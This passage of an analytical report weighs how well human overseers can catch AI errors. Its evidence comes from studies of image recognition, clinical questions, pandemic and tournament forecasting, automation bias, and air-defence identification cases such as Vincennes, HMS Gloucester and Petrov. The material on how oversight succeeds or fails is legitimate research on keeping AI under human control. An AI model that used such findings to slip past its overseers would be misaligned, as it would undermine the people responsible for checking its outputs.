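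The people did about equally well on both the old and the new photographs, while every AI did worse on the new ones. On the 590 object categories, people were about 4 percentage points more accurate than the best AI on the old photographs and about 10 points more accurate on the new ones. Most of the other categories were animals, including more than 100 breeds of dog. When all categories were included, the newest systems matched the best of the five people. The human advantage was therefore clearest for things that everyone learns to recognise, rather than for distinctions that take special study.

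In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise, each shown for a fifth of a second. People were more accurate than most standard networks, but the best new systems, some of them trained on up to a billion images, were more accurate than people on most of the sets. The systems' errors still differed from people's, and most of the systems made errors similar to one another's.

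That difference in errors seems solid. Klein, Meyen and colleagues re-examined such results in 2025 with proper confidence intervals and confirmed the general difference between people and machines. However, many of the reported differences between AIs were too small to be reliable.

Another study published in 2025, by Netta Ollikka and colleagues, tested people and AI systems on images of objects in unusual poses, such as an upside-down vehicle. People and Google's Gemini 1.5 recognised the objects very well. Most of the other AI systems did not, including versions of Claude and GPT-4 from 2024. When the images appeared only briefly, people's accuracy fell to the level of the weaker systems, but people still made different errors from the standard networks.

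An overseer who checks what an AI has recognised in ordinary photographs can therefore be useful even if the AI is more accurate overall. But the overseer may need more time to look than a fast system allows.

### Biographies and criminal records

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people and AI on the same familiar and off-distribution cases. They used three tasks:

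- predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial
- predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
- working out a person's profession, from five possibilities, by reading a short biography.

The researchers trained a simple AI for each task but left one kind of case out of its training. They left out defendants under about 25 for the two criminal justice tasks and the shortest biographies for the biography task. Online workers then judged both kinds of case. The accuracies below are for people who had no help from the AI.

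| Task | People, familiar to the AI | People, off-distribution | AI, familiar | AI, off-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

The AI's accuracy fell in all three tasks. People's accuracy fell in both criminal justice tasks, even though nobody had trained them on older defendants. Young defendants are probably harder to predict, perhaps because they have had less time to build up a record. An AI's accuracy on unfamiliar cases can therefore fall partly because those cases are hard for anyone.

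The study also gives some evidence that people's errors overlap with the AI's. The criminal justice tasks had only two possible answers, so a person working alone who agreed with a wrong AI prediction made the same error. On the release task with older defendants, people agreed with the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Given the accuracies in the table, this means people were right in only about a fifth of the cases the AI got wrong. The people and the AI saw the same seven facts about each defendant, which may explain why they so often made the same errors.

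With younger defendants, people shared significantly fewer of the AI's errors, although their overall accuracy was lower. This is evidence against the idea that experts and AI always fail together off-distribution. The evidence is limited, though, because the AI was right on only 55% of these cases, and guessing would give 50%. Many of its errors must have been close to random, and anyone would avoid about half of those.

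The accuracies are a poor guide to current systems, because the AI was a simple linear model. Liu and colleagues also chose the age and length limits to reduce the model's accuracy as much as possible. The workers were not judges or probation officers, so the study did not test professional experience.

### Medical questions that punish habit

The chess players in Bilalić's experiments missed a better move because a familiar one came to mind. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions, known as mARC-QA, written to provoke the same mistake in medicine. In one, a lethargic patient takes two drugs that increase the risk of bleeding. Doctors learn to suspect a brain bleed in such cases, but this patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to get more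 of the patient's history. The AI model GPT-4o recommended treatment to reverse the drugs.

Kim and colleagues kept a question if most of the three physicians who reviewed it thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians then took the test and averaged 66%. The best AI models of December 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored 50% and 48%. They were also overconfident, so an organisation could not have relied on their confidence to decide which answers a doctor should check.

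The physicians' lead lasted about a year. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer models. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and three other models also did about as well as the physicians. Opus was not significantly better than the physicians, whose average is highly uncertain because there were only five of them (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%).

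Shidara and colleagues then looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Opus was reliably right on 11 of these, reliably wrong on 5 and inconsistent on 4. They take this as evidence that the strongest models can avoid traps that catch people. That may be true, but choosing questions because physicians failed them makes the physicians look worse, just as choosing questions that Opus failed would make them look better.

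Assessing human oversight requires knowing what share of Opus's errors the physicians would have corrected, which can be estimated. Opus got about 25 of the 100 questions wrong in each run. Its results on the 20 hard questions imply that 5 to 11 of these errors were on hard questions. The other 14 to 20 were on questions that most of the physicians answered correctly, so a vote among the five physicians would have corrected between 57% and 80% of Opus's errors. If Opus's errors were unrelated to the physicians' errors, the figure would be 80%. The physicians could therefore have caught most of the errors of an AI that scored higher than they did, if they answered before seeing its answers.

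This estimate comes from one small and unusual test. The questions were public from early 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. The questions also covered specialities such as eye surgery and obstetrics, while the physicians worked in paediatrics, internal medicine and neurology, so specialists in the fields tested might have done better.

AI models still take statistical shortcuts. The *MedEinst* (2026) test alters diagnostic cases so that the usual answer no longer applies. Leading models were highly accurate on the ordinary cases but still very prone to these shortcuts on the altered ones. A high score on mARC-QA therefore doesn't show that a model will notice when a routine case has changed.

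### Forecasts in a new pandemic

COVID-19 was new to experts and computer models. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict what would happen by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists.

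| | Experts' median forecast | Public's median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |

The experts forecast this novel situation clearly better than the public, including members of the public who were good with numbers. But a typical expert's forecast of deaths was still wrong by a factor of 2.5. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Only 36% of the experts' ranges for deaths contained the actual number, compared with 10% of the public's, so even the experts were overconfident.

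No AI took part in that survey, and at that stage there was often little to compare people with. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports forecasts collected from American specialists between February and May 2020, when few computer models were making public predictions. Experts can offer a judgement before there are enough data to build a model, which is an advantage even if the judgement is poor.

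In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts from volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. The volunteers, about half of whom described themselves as experts, predicted cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The researchers compared the average of these forecasts with a combined forecast from other research teams' models, which were statistical and epidemiological models, not modern AI systems.

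Each forecast received a penalty that grew with its distance from the outcome and its uncertainty. The people's penalty was 11% smaller than the models' for cases two weeks ahead, but 26% larger for deaths. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, which reviews this research, mentions a British study in which people also did better than models on cases and worse on deaths, even when only the self-described experts were counted.

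One possible reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, so a model can calculate them from cases that have already occurred. Future cases depend more on new restrictions and how people behave, which a person can learn about from the news. If so, people did better where they had information the models lacked. However, the sample was small. A typical forecast combined the views of six people, and only two people, both authors of the study, took part every week.

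By late 2020 the disease was also no longer new. Bosse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people beat computer models at predicting two American flu seasons, when they had many past seasons to draw on. People did slightly worse than the models at predicting the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a virus that had hardly ever appeared in the Americas. This is only one outbreak, but it counts against the idea that human judgement is most valuable when a situation is new to everyone.

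### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with AI bots on questions about future events. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professionals answered 96 of the 348 questions given to the bots. Metaculus's reports from that year have titles such as *Pro Forecasters Crush Bots*.

In the spring 2026 comparison, Metaculus set ten professionals against the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The two sides were statistically tied, and they tied again on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) gives the professionals a lead of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier.

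Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) came to a similar conclusion from a different test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. *The copier line*, a critique of this result, points out that on some questions the forecasters could see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. If a person and an AI both stay close to the same market price, their scores and their errors will be similar.

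A tie therefore doesn't establish whether a person could correct the AI. Byun and Wilder measured how closely human and AI errors were correlated in two sets of forecasts. On ForecastBench, the correlation between the errors of human experts and GPT-5 was 0.96. When people and AI models predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

The figure of 0.96 probably exaggerates the overlap in judgement. If two forecasters answer 50% to every yes-or-no question, each is off by 0.5 every time, in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1. This happens because the events are unpredictable, and it would happen even if the two forecasters reasoned differently. The human forecasts in this dataset also had an average squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25 at worst. Real experts should do much better than that,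 so the data or the scoring may be flawed.

The paper, presented in July 2026, also tested whether the relation between human and AI forecasts stays the same when the topic changes. Byun and Wilder combined the two forecasts as follows:

combined forecast = β₀ + β₁ × human forecast + β₂ × AI forecast

They chose the weights using every topic except one, then tested the formula on the topic left out. For comparison, they also chose weights using other experiments on that topic. The table gives the average squared error, in thousandths, for four of the ten social science topics.

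| Topic | Weights from the same topic | Weights from other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration attitudes | 0.47 | 2.94 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.39 | 2.62 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 13.28 | 20.46 |
| Transgender rights | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Using weights from other topics made the error six times as large on immigration but made no difference on transgender rights. Byun and Wilder could not reliably predict where this would increase the error, even from changes in how closely the human and AI forecasts were related. With only about four experiments per topic, some of these differences may be due to chance. But an organisation that learns how much weight to give its overseer in one kind of case should not assume the same weight suits another.

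### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player copes with simple on-screen games designed to be new to them. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. They require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while leading AI models scored below 1%. The gap is very large, even though the two figures measure different things. The human figure means that test-takers between them solved every game, not that each person did. The AI score depends not only on solving the games but also on how efficiently the model does so compared with people.

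The gap closed within eight months. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%.

The same model scored much higher when the software around it suited it. This matters for oversight because a test of the model in one setup may not predict how it will behave in another. With the model at 70.3%, a person may still do better in some games, but this test is no longer evidence that AI can't handle new situations that people can handle.

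### What happens when people see the AI's answer

Most of these comparisons had people and AI work separately. This gives an overseer the best chance of being right when the AI is wrong, but many real overseers see the AI's answer first.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Some had no AI help. Others saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, the patient's data with AI notes highlighting the relevant parts, or both.

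Participants with AI did 53% to 67% better than those without it when its estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. In the most misleading cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Adding the notes to the estimates made little difference. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it. A four-way table comparing separate answers from people and the AI would have shown many AI errors that people could correct, but participants lost this advantage once they saw the AI's misleading estimates. The estimates seem to have changed how participants interpreted the patient's condition. Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants were being lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

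These percentages describe the AI's best and worst cases, so they don't show whether it helped or harmed on average. Nearly all the participants were students. Licensed nurses might resist a misleading estimate better, but the 12 who took part are too few to tell. Morey and colleagues report that in such studies neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

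The study by Liu and colleagues had a similar result with much simpler tasks. People agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers when they were shown those answers, on both familiar and off-distribution cases. Seeing the answers made people more accurate overall in the biography task but not in the criminal justice tasks. Some participants could also change details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. In the criminal justice tasks, they found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it made them no better at rejecting wrong predictions.

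Merely believing that an answer came from an AI can affect people. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The work and grade were the same, so any difference in the teachers' responses came from the label.

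Teachers in both groups were about equally likely to correct grades that were too generous, but they were significantly less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought an AI had given it. The researchers suggest that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge the harsh AI grades.

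Overseers may therefore correct one kind of AI error well and another poorly. A person might readily override an AI that seems too relaxed but hesitate to override one that seems cautious, so an assessor should count missed problems and false alarms separately. The experiment involved familiar schoolwork, so we don't know whether the effect is larger or smaller in a novel situation.

Shi and colleagues' raters also caught far fewer of the AI's errors when they had its help. Raters, nursing students and online workers all showed similar results, so the effect is probably general, although its size varies widely.

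### Everyday experience and professional experience

Many claims that people cope better than AI with unfamiliar cases are now out of date:

| Older finding | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People recognise objects in changed images more accurately than AI (2020) | The best systems had caught up on most kinds of altered image by 2021 |
| People and image-recognition systems make different errors (2021) | Still holds, according to the 2025 re-examination |
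| People beat computer models at forecasting COVID-19 cases (2020–21) | Still holds for those models, which were not modern AI |
| Physicians beat AI on questions that punish habit (February 2025) | No longer holds |
| Professional forecasters clearly beat bots (2025) | No longer holds |
| People can solve new games that defeat AI (March 2026) | No longer holds as a general claim |

The findings that no longer hold are about whether people or AI are more accurate, which is a separate question from whether a person can catch an AI's errors. The physicians scored lower than Claude 4.1 Opus but could probably have corrected most of its mistakes. A person can still be useful in overseeing a more accurate AI, as long as the two fail on different cases and the organisation can tell whose answer to trust.

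Everyday perception is the best reason to expect people and AI to fail differently. People have spent their lives seeing objects from every angle and in every kind of light, so a strange photograph is hardly novel to them even though it is off-distribution for the AI. The same may have been true of the games, since people have a lot of practice with objects and simple rules. People gain this experience whatever their job, so an organisation can reasonably expect any overseer with enough time and a clear view to draw on it.

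Professional judgement is less dependable because its range of experience is narrower. Epidemiologists had seen many outbreaks by 2020, but none like COVID-19. Their knowledge helped them do better than the public, but most were still far too confident. People also seem to lose their advantage when they have only the information the AI has. In the release task, people who saw the same seven facts as the AI also made about four-fifths of its errors on familiar cases. But people who forecast COVID-19 cases could follow the news, and did better than the models.

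This comparison between everyday and professional experience is tentative because there is much less evidence on professionals. That evidence comes from five physicians, a survey of experts that did not include an AI, a handful of volunteer forecasters and a group made up mainly of nursing students. None of these studies tested experienced professionals and a current AI on the same real change in conditions while also giving the professionals their usual sources of information and recording who was wrong on each case.

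Such a study would also go out of date quickly. The physicians' advantage on mARC-QA disappeared in about a year, and the advantage on new games in eight months. An organisation that measures how its overseers' errors overlap with its AI's should therefore record the AI version and setup it tested, and repeat the test when either changes. A newer version will probably make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for the overseer to catch.

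## A worked assessment: identifying aircraft and missiles in air defence

Air defence crews must decide whether a radar contact is hostile, often within minutes and sometimes within seconds. On a warship, they do this in the combat information centre, where displays show each contact's track number, position, speed, height and course. The ship can also send an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a civil or military code. A captain who is unsure can warn the contact by radio or ask a fighter pilot to look at it, but there may be no time for either. Hundreds of people could die if the crew fires at an airliner or fails to fire at a missile.

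An AI classifier would add a label to each contact, such as "airliner" or "anti-ship missile". The officer's task would then change from identifying the contact to judging whether the label is right.

### The checks applied to three kinds of contact

The checks give different results for different contacts, so the table separates three cases. Its entries are estimates based mainly on evidence from other fields, because navies rarely publish the counts an assessor would need.

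| | Routine traffic | A known weapon in an unusual setting | An unprecedented tactic or sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An airliner on a published route | A missile among returning friendly aircraft | A satellite reports missiles that do not exist |
| Cue validity | High, since most aircraft follow routes and send codes | Moderate, since the weapon resembles harmless traffic in some ways | Unknown, and familiar cues may mislead |
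| Practice | Thousands of contacts | Mostly exercises | None with this case |
| Feedback | Plentiful, but nearly always "harmless" | Good in exercises, rare in combat | None until afterwards, if ever |
| Likely alarm accuracy | About 0.5% | About 70% during an attack | Impossible to estimate |
| Expected shared failure | Low, though a stressed crew may fail alone | Moderate, and lower if the officer has cues the AI lacks | High if both depend on the same sensor |

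The two alarm accuracies assume that the officer's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 50. If 1 contact in 10,000 is hostile, an alarm has a 50/10,049 chance of being right, or 0.5%. If 1 in 20 is hostile, as might happen during an attack, the chance is 50/69, or 72%. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would produce a similar contrast. An alarm about routine traffic can justify a radio call or a closer look, but it can hardly ever justify firing a missile.

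### How officers on Aegis cruisers decide

Aegis is the US Navy's radar and fire-control system for air defence. In 1996, George Kaempf and three colleagues, including Klein, published a study of how experienced officers on Aegis cruisers made decisions in air defence incidents. The officers mostly recognised a situation and the response that went with it, much as the recognition-primed decision model predicts. They focused more on working out what was happening than on comparing possible actions.

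Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report figures from a 1993 analysis by Kaempf and two colleagues. When officers assessed a situation, 87% of their information use involved matching events to ones they had seen before, and another 12% involved constructing a story to explain the events. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement.

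These percentages describe how officers reached their decisions, so an officer who matches a contact to the wrong pattern still counts as matching. They suggest that officers should do well with routine traffic and known weapons. An unprecedented tactic would require story-building, which officers seldom do, under the same time pressure.

### HMS Gloucester, 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* was escorting the US battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait. According to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship just before five in the morning. One fell into the sea, and *Gloucester* shot down the other.

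Michael Riley, the officer watching *Gloucester*'s radar, had judged the contact to be a missile, although it looked identical to the American aircraft that regularly returned over the same coast. Connors recounts in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions* that Riley believed the contact was moving faster than an aircraft, but that experts who replayed the radar tapes concluded he could not have determined its speed in the time he had.

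Further analysis suggested another explanation. The missile flew lower than the aircraft, so it took longer to emerge from the clutter of radar echoes over the land. It therefore first appeared further out to sea, which made it seem faster. If so, Riley had learned where returning aircraft normally appeared and noticed that the missile appeared somewhere else, but he mistook this for a difference in speed.

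This explanation is plausible, and it fits the theory that experts recognise cues they cannot name. But the analysts already knew that the contact was a missile, and people who search a recording for some difference between a missile and an aircraft are likely to find one. The analysts could have tested the explanation by checking whether Riley, or officers like him, could pick out low-flying contacts from unlabelled recordings.

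The incident gives very little information about Riley's hit rate, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. His restraint with friendly aircraft may be better evidence. If he had watched 100 of them return without mistaking any for a missile, his false alarm rate would probably be below 3%. An assessor would need the actual number, but people who tell the story focus on the missile.

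The circumstances also made a missile more likely than usual. *Missouri* had been shelling the coast, and the crew of an American aircraft saw the two missiles launch and reported it. If that warning had reached Riley, much weaker radar evidence would have been enough for him to identify the contact as a missile.

Later the same day, another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, warned of a missile that did not exist. Its crew had seen smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, and an automatic gun on the US frigate *Jarrett* locked on to the chaff and fired. Some of its rounds hit *Missouri*, causing what the Navy called superficial damage. A mistaken human alarm had therefore led to an error by an automated weapon. *Exeter*'s alarm is much less famous than Riley's, but an estimate of how often such alarms are right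 has to include both.

The table classes the Silkworm as a known weapon in an unusual setting. A classifier that used only speed and echo size might have labelled it a friendly aircraft, and Riley could then have corrected the label. A classifier that also recorded where contacts emerged from the clutter could have used Riley's cue more consistently than he did. But its designers would first have had to discover the cue, which Riley could not have described to them.

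### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, *Vincennes* shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a battle that aircraft might join. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark*, whose crew did not fire back, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The airliner had left later than scheduled and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. A crew member reported a military IFF code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

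Other information pointed to an airliner:

- The aircraft was in a commercial air corridor.
- Its transponder was sending a civil code.
- The ship detected none of the radar signals that an attacking F-14 would be likely to send.
- It was climbing steadily, although members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

The Navy's inquiry found that the Aegis system had recorded the climb correctly. It concluded that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected had probably contributed to the mistake. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, instead writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. The inquiry's findings make this doubtful, because a crew that trusted the altitude on its displays would have had good reason to hold fire.

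One later explanation for the false report that the airliner was descending is a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner had received a new number, and the system had given its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

According to the table, people should perform best on routine traffic such as Flight 655, but the gun battle made the situation unusual. An assessor who classifies cases only by the contact would miss this and could wrongly apply a crew's peacetime record to wartime. A classifier using only the track data might well have been right, because neither the battle nor the *Stark* would have influenced its output. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the same contact not to be a threat, so another person could also have corrected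 the error.

### What the Navy's research programme learned

After the shootdown, a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress tested officers in simulated air defence missions. Morrison and colleagues report that even experienced officers periodically lost track of what was happening. Some confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, or remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information, and some judged a contact by old intelligence or by what similar contacts had done. Time pressure and ambiguous information made such biases worse.

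Several of these mistakes closely resemble those on *Vincennes*. This suggests that the crew's errors were not peculiar to one ship, so replacing its officers with equally experienced ones would not have been enough.

The researchers designed a display to reduce how much officers had to remember. It showed each contact's past heights and a small arrow indicating whether it was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For instance, an officer who treated a contact as a threat might have to assume that it carried a weapon. The researchers deliberately left the decision to the officers.

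Eight expert teams each worked through two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with an earlier version of the display and two without it. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats and needed less discussion to clarify the situation. They may have been better at telling contacts apart or readier to act, and an assessor would need to count mistaken engagements to know which.

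An AI classifier's screen could likewise list the evidence against a label, which an officer could then check. A confidence score would show only how highly the AI rated the label. The trial's scenarios were hard, but they involved threats that the designers could imagine, so the trial is better evidence about known weapons than about unprecedented tactics.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

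According to Kania, Petrov's main reason was that a real American attack would involve a massive number of missiles rather than a few. He later added that he did not fully trust the new system and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also described his decision as partly a guess. He relied on knowledge of how the United States would probably fight and how the equipment could fail. His judgement was not expert intuition in the strict sense, because he could not have recognised a nuclear attack from experience.

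That kind of knowledge is the best protection available in the right-hand column of the table, and ground radar gave him information that the satellites did not. But the argument about numbers has a weakness, because an enemy who knew that Soviet officers would dismiss a small attack could have begun with a few missiles aimed at their command centres.

His success is also weak evidence of skill because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 90% of attacks, and it gives a false warning on 1 night in 1,000. The odds that a warning is real are then 0.000009 to 0.001, a probability of about 1%. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would be right about 99% of the time. He would have done as well as Petrov that night, and only a real attack could have shown a difference between them.

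Kania suggests that another officer might have trusted the system, which could have led to nuclear war. This may be true, although Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the warning for war to follow. We cannot infer from one officer's behaviour how many others would have done the same. A navy or air force could find out by giving many duty officers an unannounced false warning in a simulator, mixed with simulated attacks of different sizes.

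Other operators have accepted a machine's mistake. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, which Kania attributes to naïve trust in the system and inadequate preparation. One was a British Tornado, which the Patriot system classified as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms. The Tornado's IFF was probably not working, so the crew and the system lacked the same information and failed together, as the table predicts when both depend on the same data.

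### How far exercises can replace combat

Few officers will see enough real attacks to learn from them, so most of their practice has to come from exercises. An exercise can meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, but only for the attacks its organisers include.

A real opponent tries to look normal and can change tactics after learning which cues the defenders use. Suppose that 80% of attackers in an exercise leave the commercial air corridors, compared with 2% of harmless aircraft, so leaving a corridor has a likelihood ratio of 40. If a real opponent learns this and only 10% of its attackers leave the corridors, the ratio falls to 5. If 1 contact in 20 is hostile, the chance that a contact leaving a corridor is an attacker drops from 68% to 21%. An officer who relied only on this cue would also miss 90% of attackers, instead of 20%.

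This is a concept shift that the opponent causes on purpose. A classifier trained on the same exercises would have learned the same cue, so the officer and the classifier would probably fail together. More exercises of the same kind would only make both more confident.

Exercises can still teach cues that are hard to fake. An attacker can copy a transponder code fairly easily, but a missile cannot fly as slowly as a light aircraft and still arrive quickly. Officers can also learn which checks an opponent would find hard to defeat, such as a visual inspection by a fighter pilot.

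A separate team should play the opponent and be judged successful only if it deceives the defenders. Its members should know which cues the officers and the classifier use. As in other training for surprises, the exercise also needs long periods of harmless traffic and one tactic that appears only in the final test. Even then, the exercise measures how well the crew handles that team's ideas, and the real opponent may have better ones.

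### Whether people are better when uncertainty is high

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued that people should handle the most uncertain decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) divides tasks into four levels. Skills, such as keeping an aircraft level, are the easiest to automate, and rules, such as a checklist, are also fairly easy. Knowledge-based reasoning is needed when no rule fits the situation, and expertise is needed when uncertainty is highest. Her example of knowledge-based reasoning is the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines. She argues that algorithms cannot generalise well enough to do this, and that a learning system is not guaranteed to detect a pattern that is new to it.

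Some of her evidence is out of date. For example, she cites image-recognition systems that were 60–70% accurate on 1,000 categories, and far better ones now exist. The lack of a guarantee is still a reasonable worry, but it applies to people too.

The table also suggests that "uncertainty" covers two different situations. The Silkworm was hard to distinguish from an aircraft, but a useful cue existed and Riley had probably had a chance to learn it. An unprecedented tactic may have no cue that anyone has learned. Her claim is therefore most convincing for known weapons in unusual settings. Petrov's case gives it some support for the situations in the right-hand column, if the person understands how the sensor can fail and can consult another one.

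Cummings was more doubtful about people two years later, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She describes how American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones in 1994 and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but this information did not reach the controller talking to the pilots. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths. Cummings concludes that putting people under time pressure with too much information is very far from meaningful human control.

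She still thought people had to identify moving targets, because computer vision was even less reliable. But she proposed requiring human certification instead of human control. People would approve the target in advance, and testing would have to show that the weapon identified such targets better than people do in similar circumstances.

Certification could work well for routine traffic and known weapons, because testers can collect enough cases to compare people and machines. It would probably have favoured a machine in the conditions that *Vincennes* faced. Nobody can certify a weapon, or a person, against a tactic that no one has thought of. A certificate would need to state the conditions it covers, and someone would still have to notice when the weapon was operating outside those conditions.

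### Heller on the idealised human

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Heller argued that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. Real soldiers may be exhausted and terrified, and psychologists have documented many biases that affect people in such conditions. Heller distinguishes between being able to make an accurate decision and actually making one.

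The *Vincennes* shootdown fits his argument closely. He describes availability bias, in which people overestimate the chance of events they can easily recall, and a crew in the Gulf could easily recall the attack on the *Stark*. The shootdown also shows that experienced officers with good data can still make a bad decision.

Some of his evidence is less relevant to experts. He cites a 2002 study by Joshua Correll and colleagues, in which people decided quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Race did not affect their ability to tell guns from other objects, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. Heller describes the participants as police officers, although they were students and other civilians. When Correll and colleagues tested police in 2007, the officers were more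 accurate than civilians and did not need less certainty before shooting Black men, though they still showed racial bias in their response times. Training may therefore correct some of the errors that Heller describes.

Heller also predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. A fair comparison would use real machines as well as real people, such as the automatic gun that fired at chaff and the Patriot system that misclassified a Tornado, though both are much older than current AI. His argument gives a good reason to doubt the officer when a tactic is unprecedented, but it doesn't give any reason to trust the classifier.

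### Goldfarb and Lindsay on judgement

In a 2022 article in *International Security*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, and they use "prediction" broadly to mean filling in missing information. A decision also needs data and judgement, by which they mean deciding what matters and how to weigh the possible outcomes. When prediction becomes easier, organisations use more of it and so need more data and judgement. Opponents will also have more reason to attack the data and confuse the judgement.

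Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work when the data are good and the judgement is clear. If the data are good but the judgement is difficult, people and machines should work together. If the data are poor and the judgement is difficult, people should decide. They use the term "premature automation" for cases where an organisation automates a decision because the goal is clear, even though the data are poor.

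A ship's defence against missiles illustrates that last danger. Everyone agrees that the crew should destroy a missile and spare an airliner, but an opponent may be corrupting the data used to tell them apart. This therefore supports keeping people involved in the right-hand column of the table.

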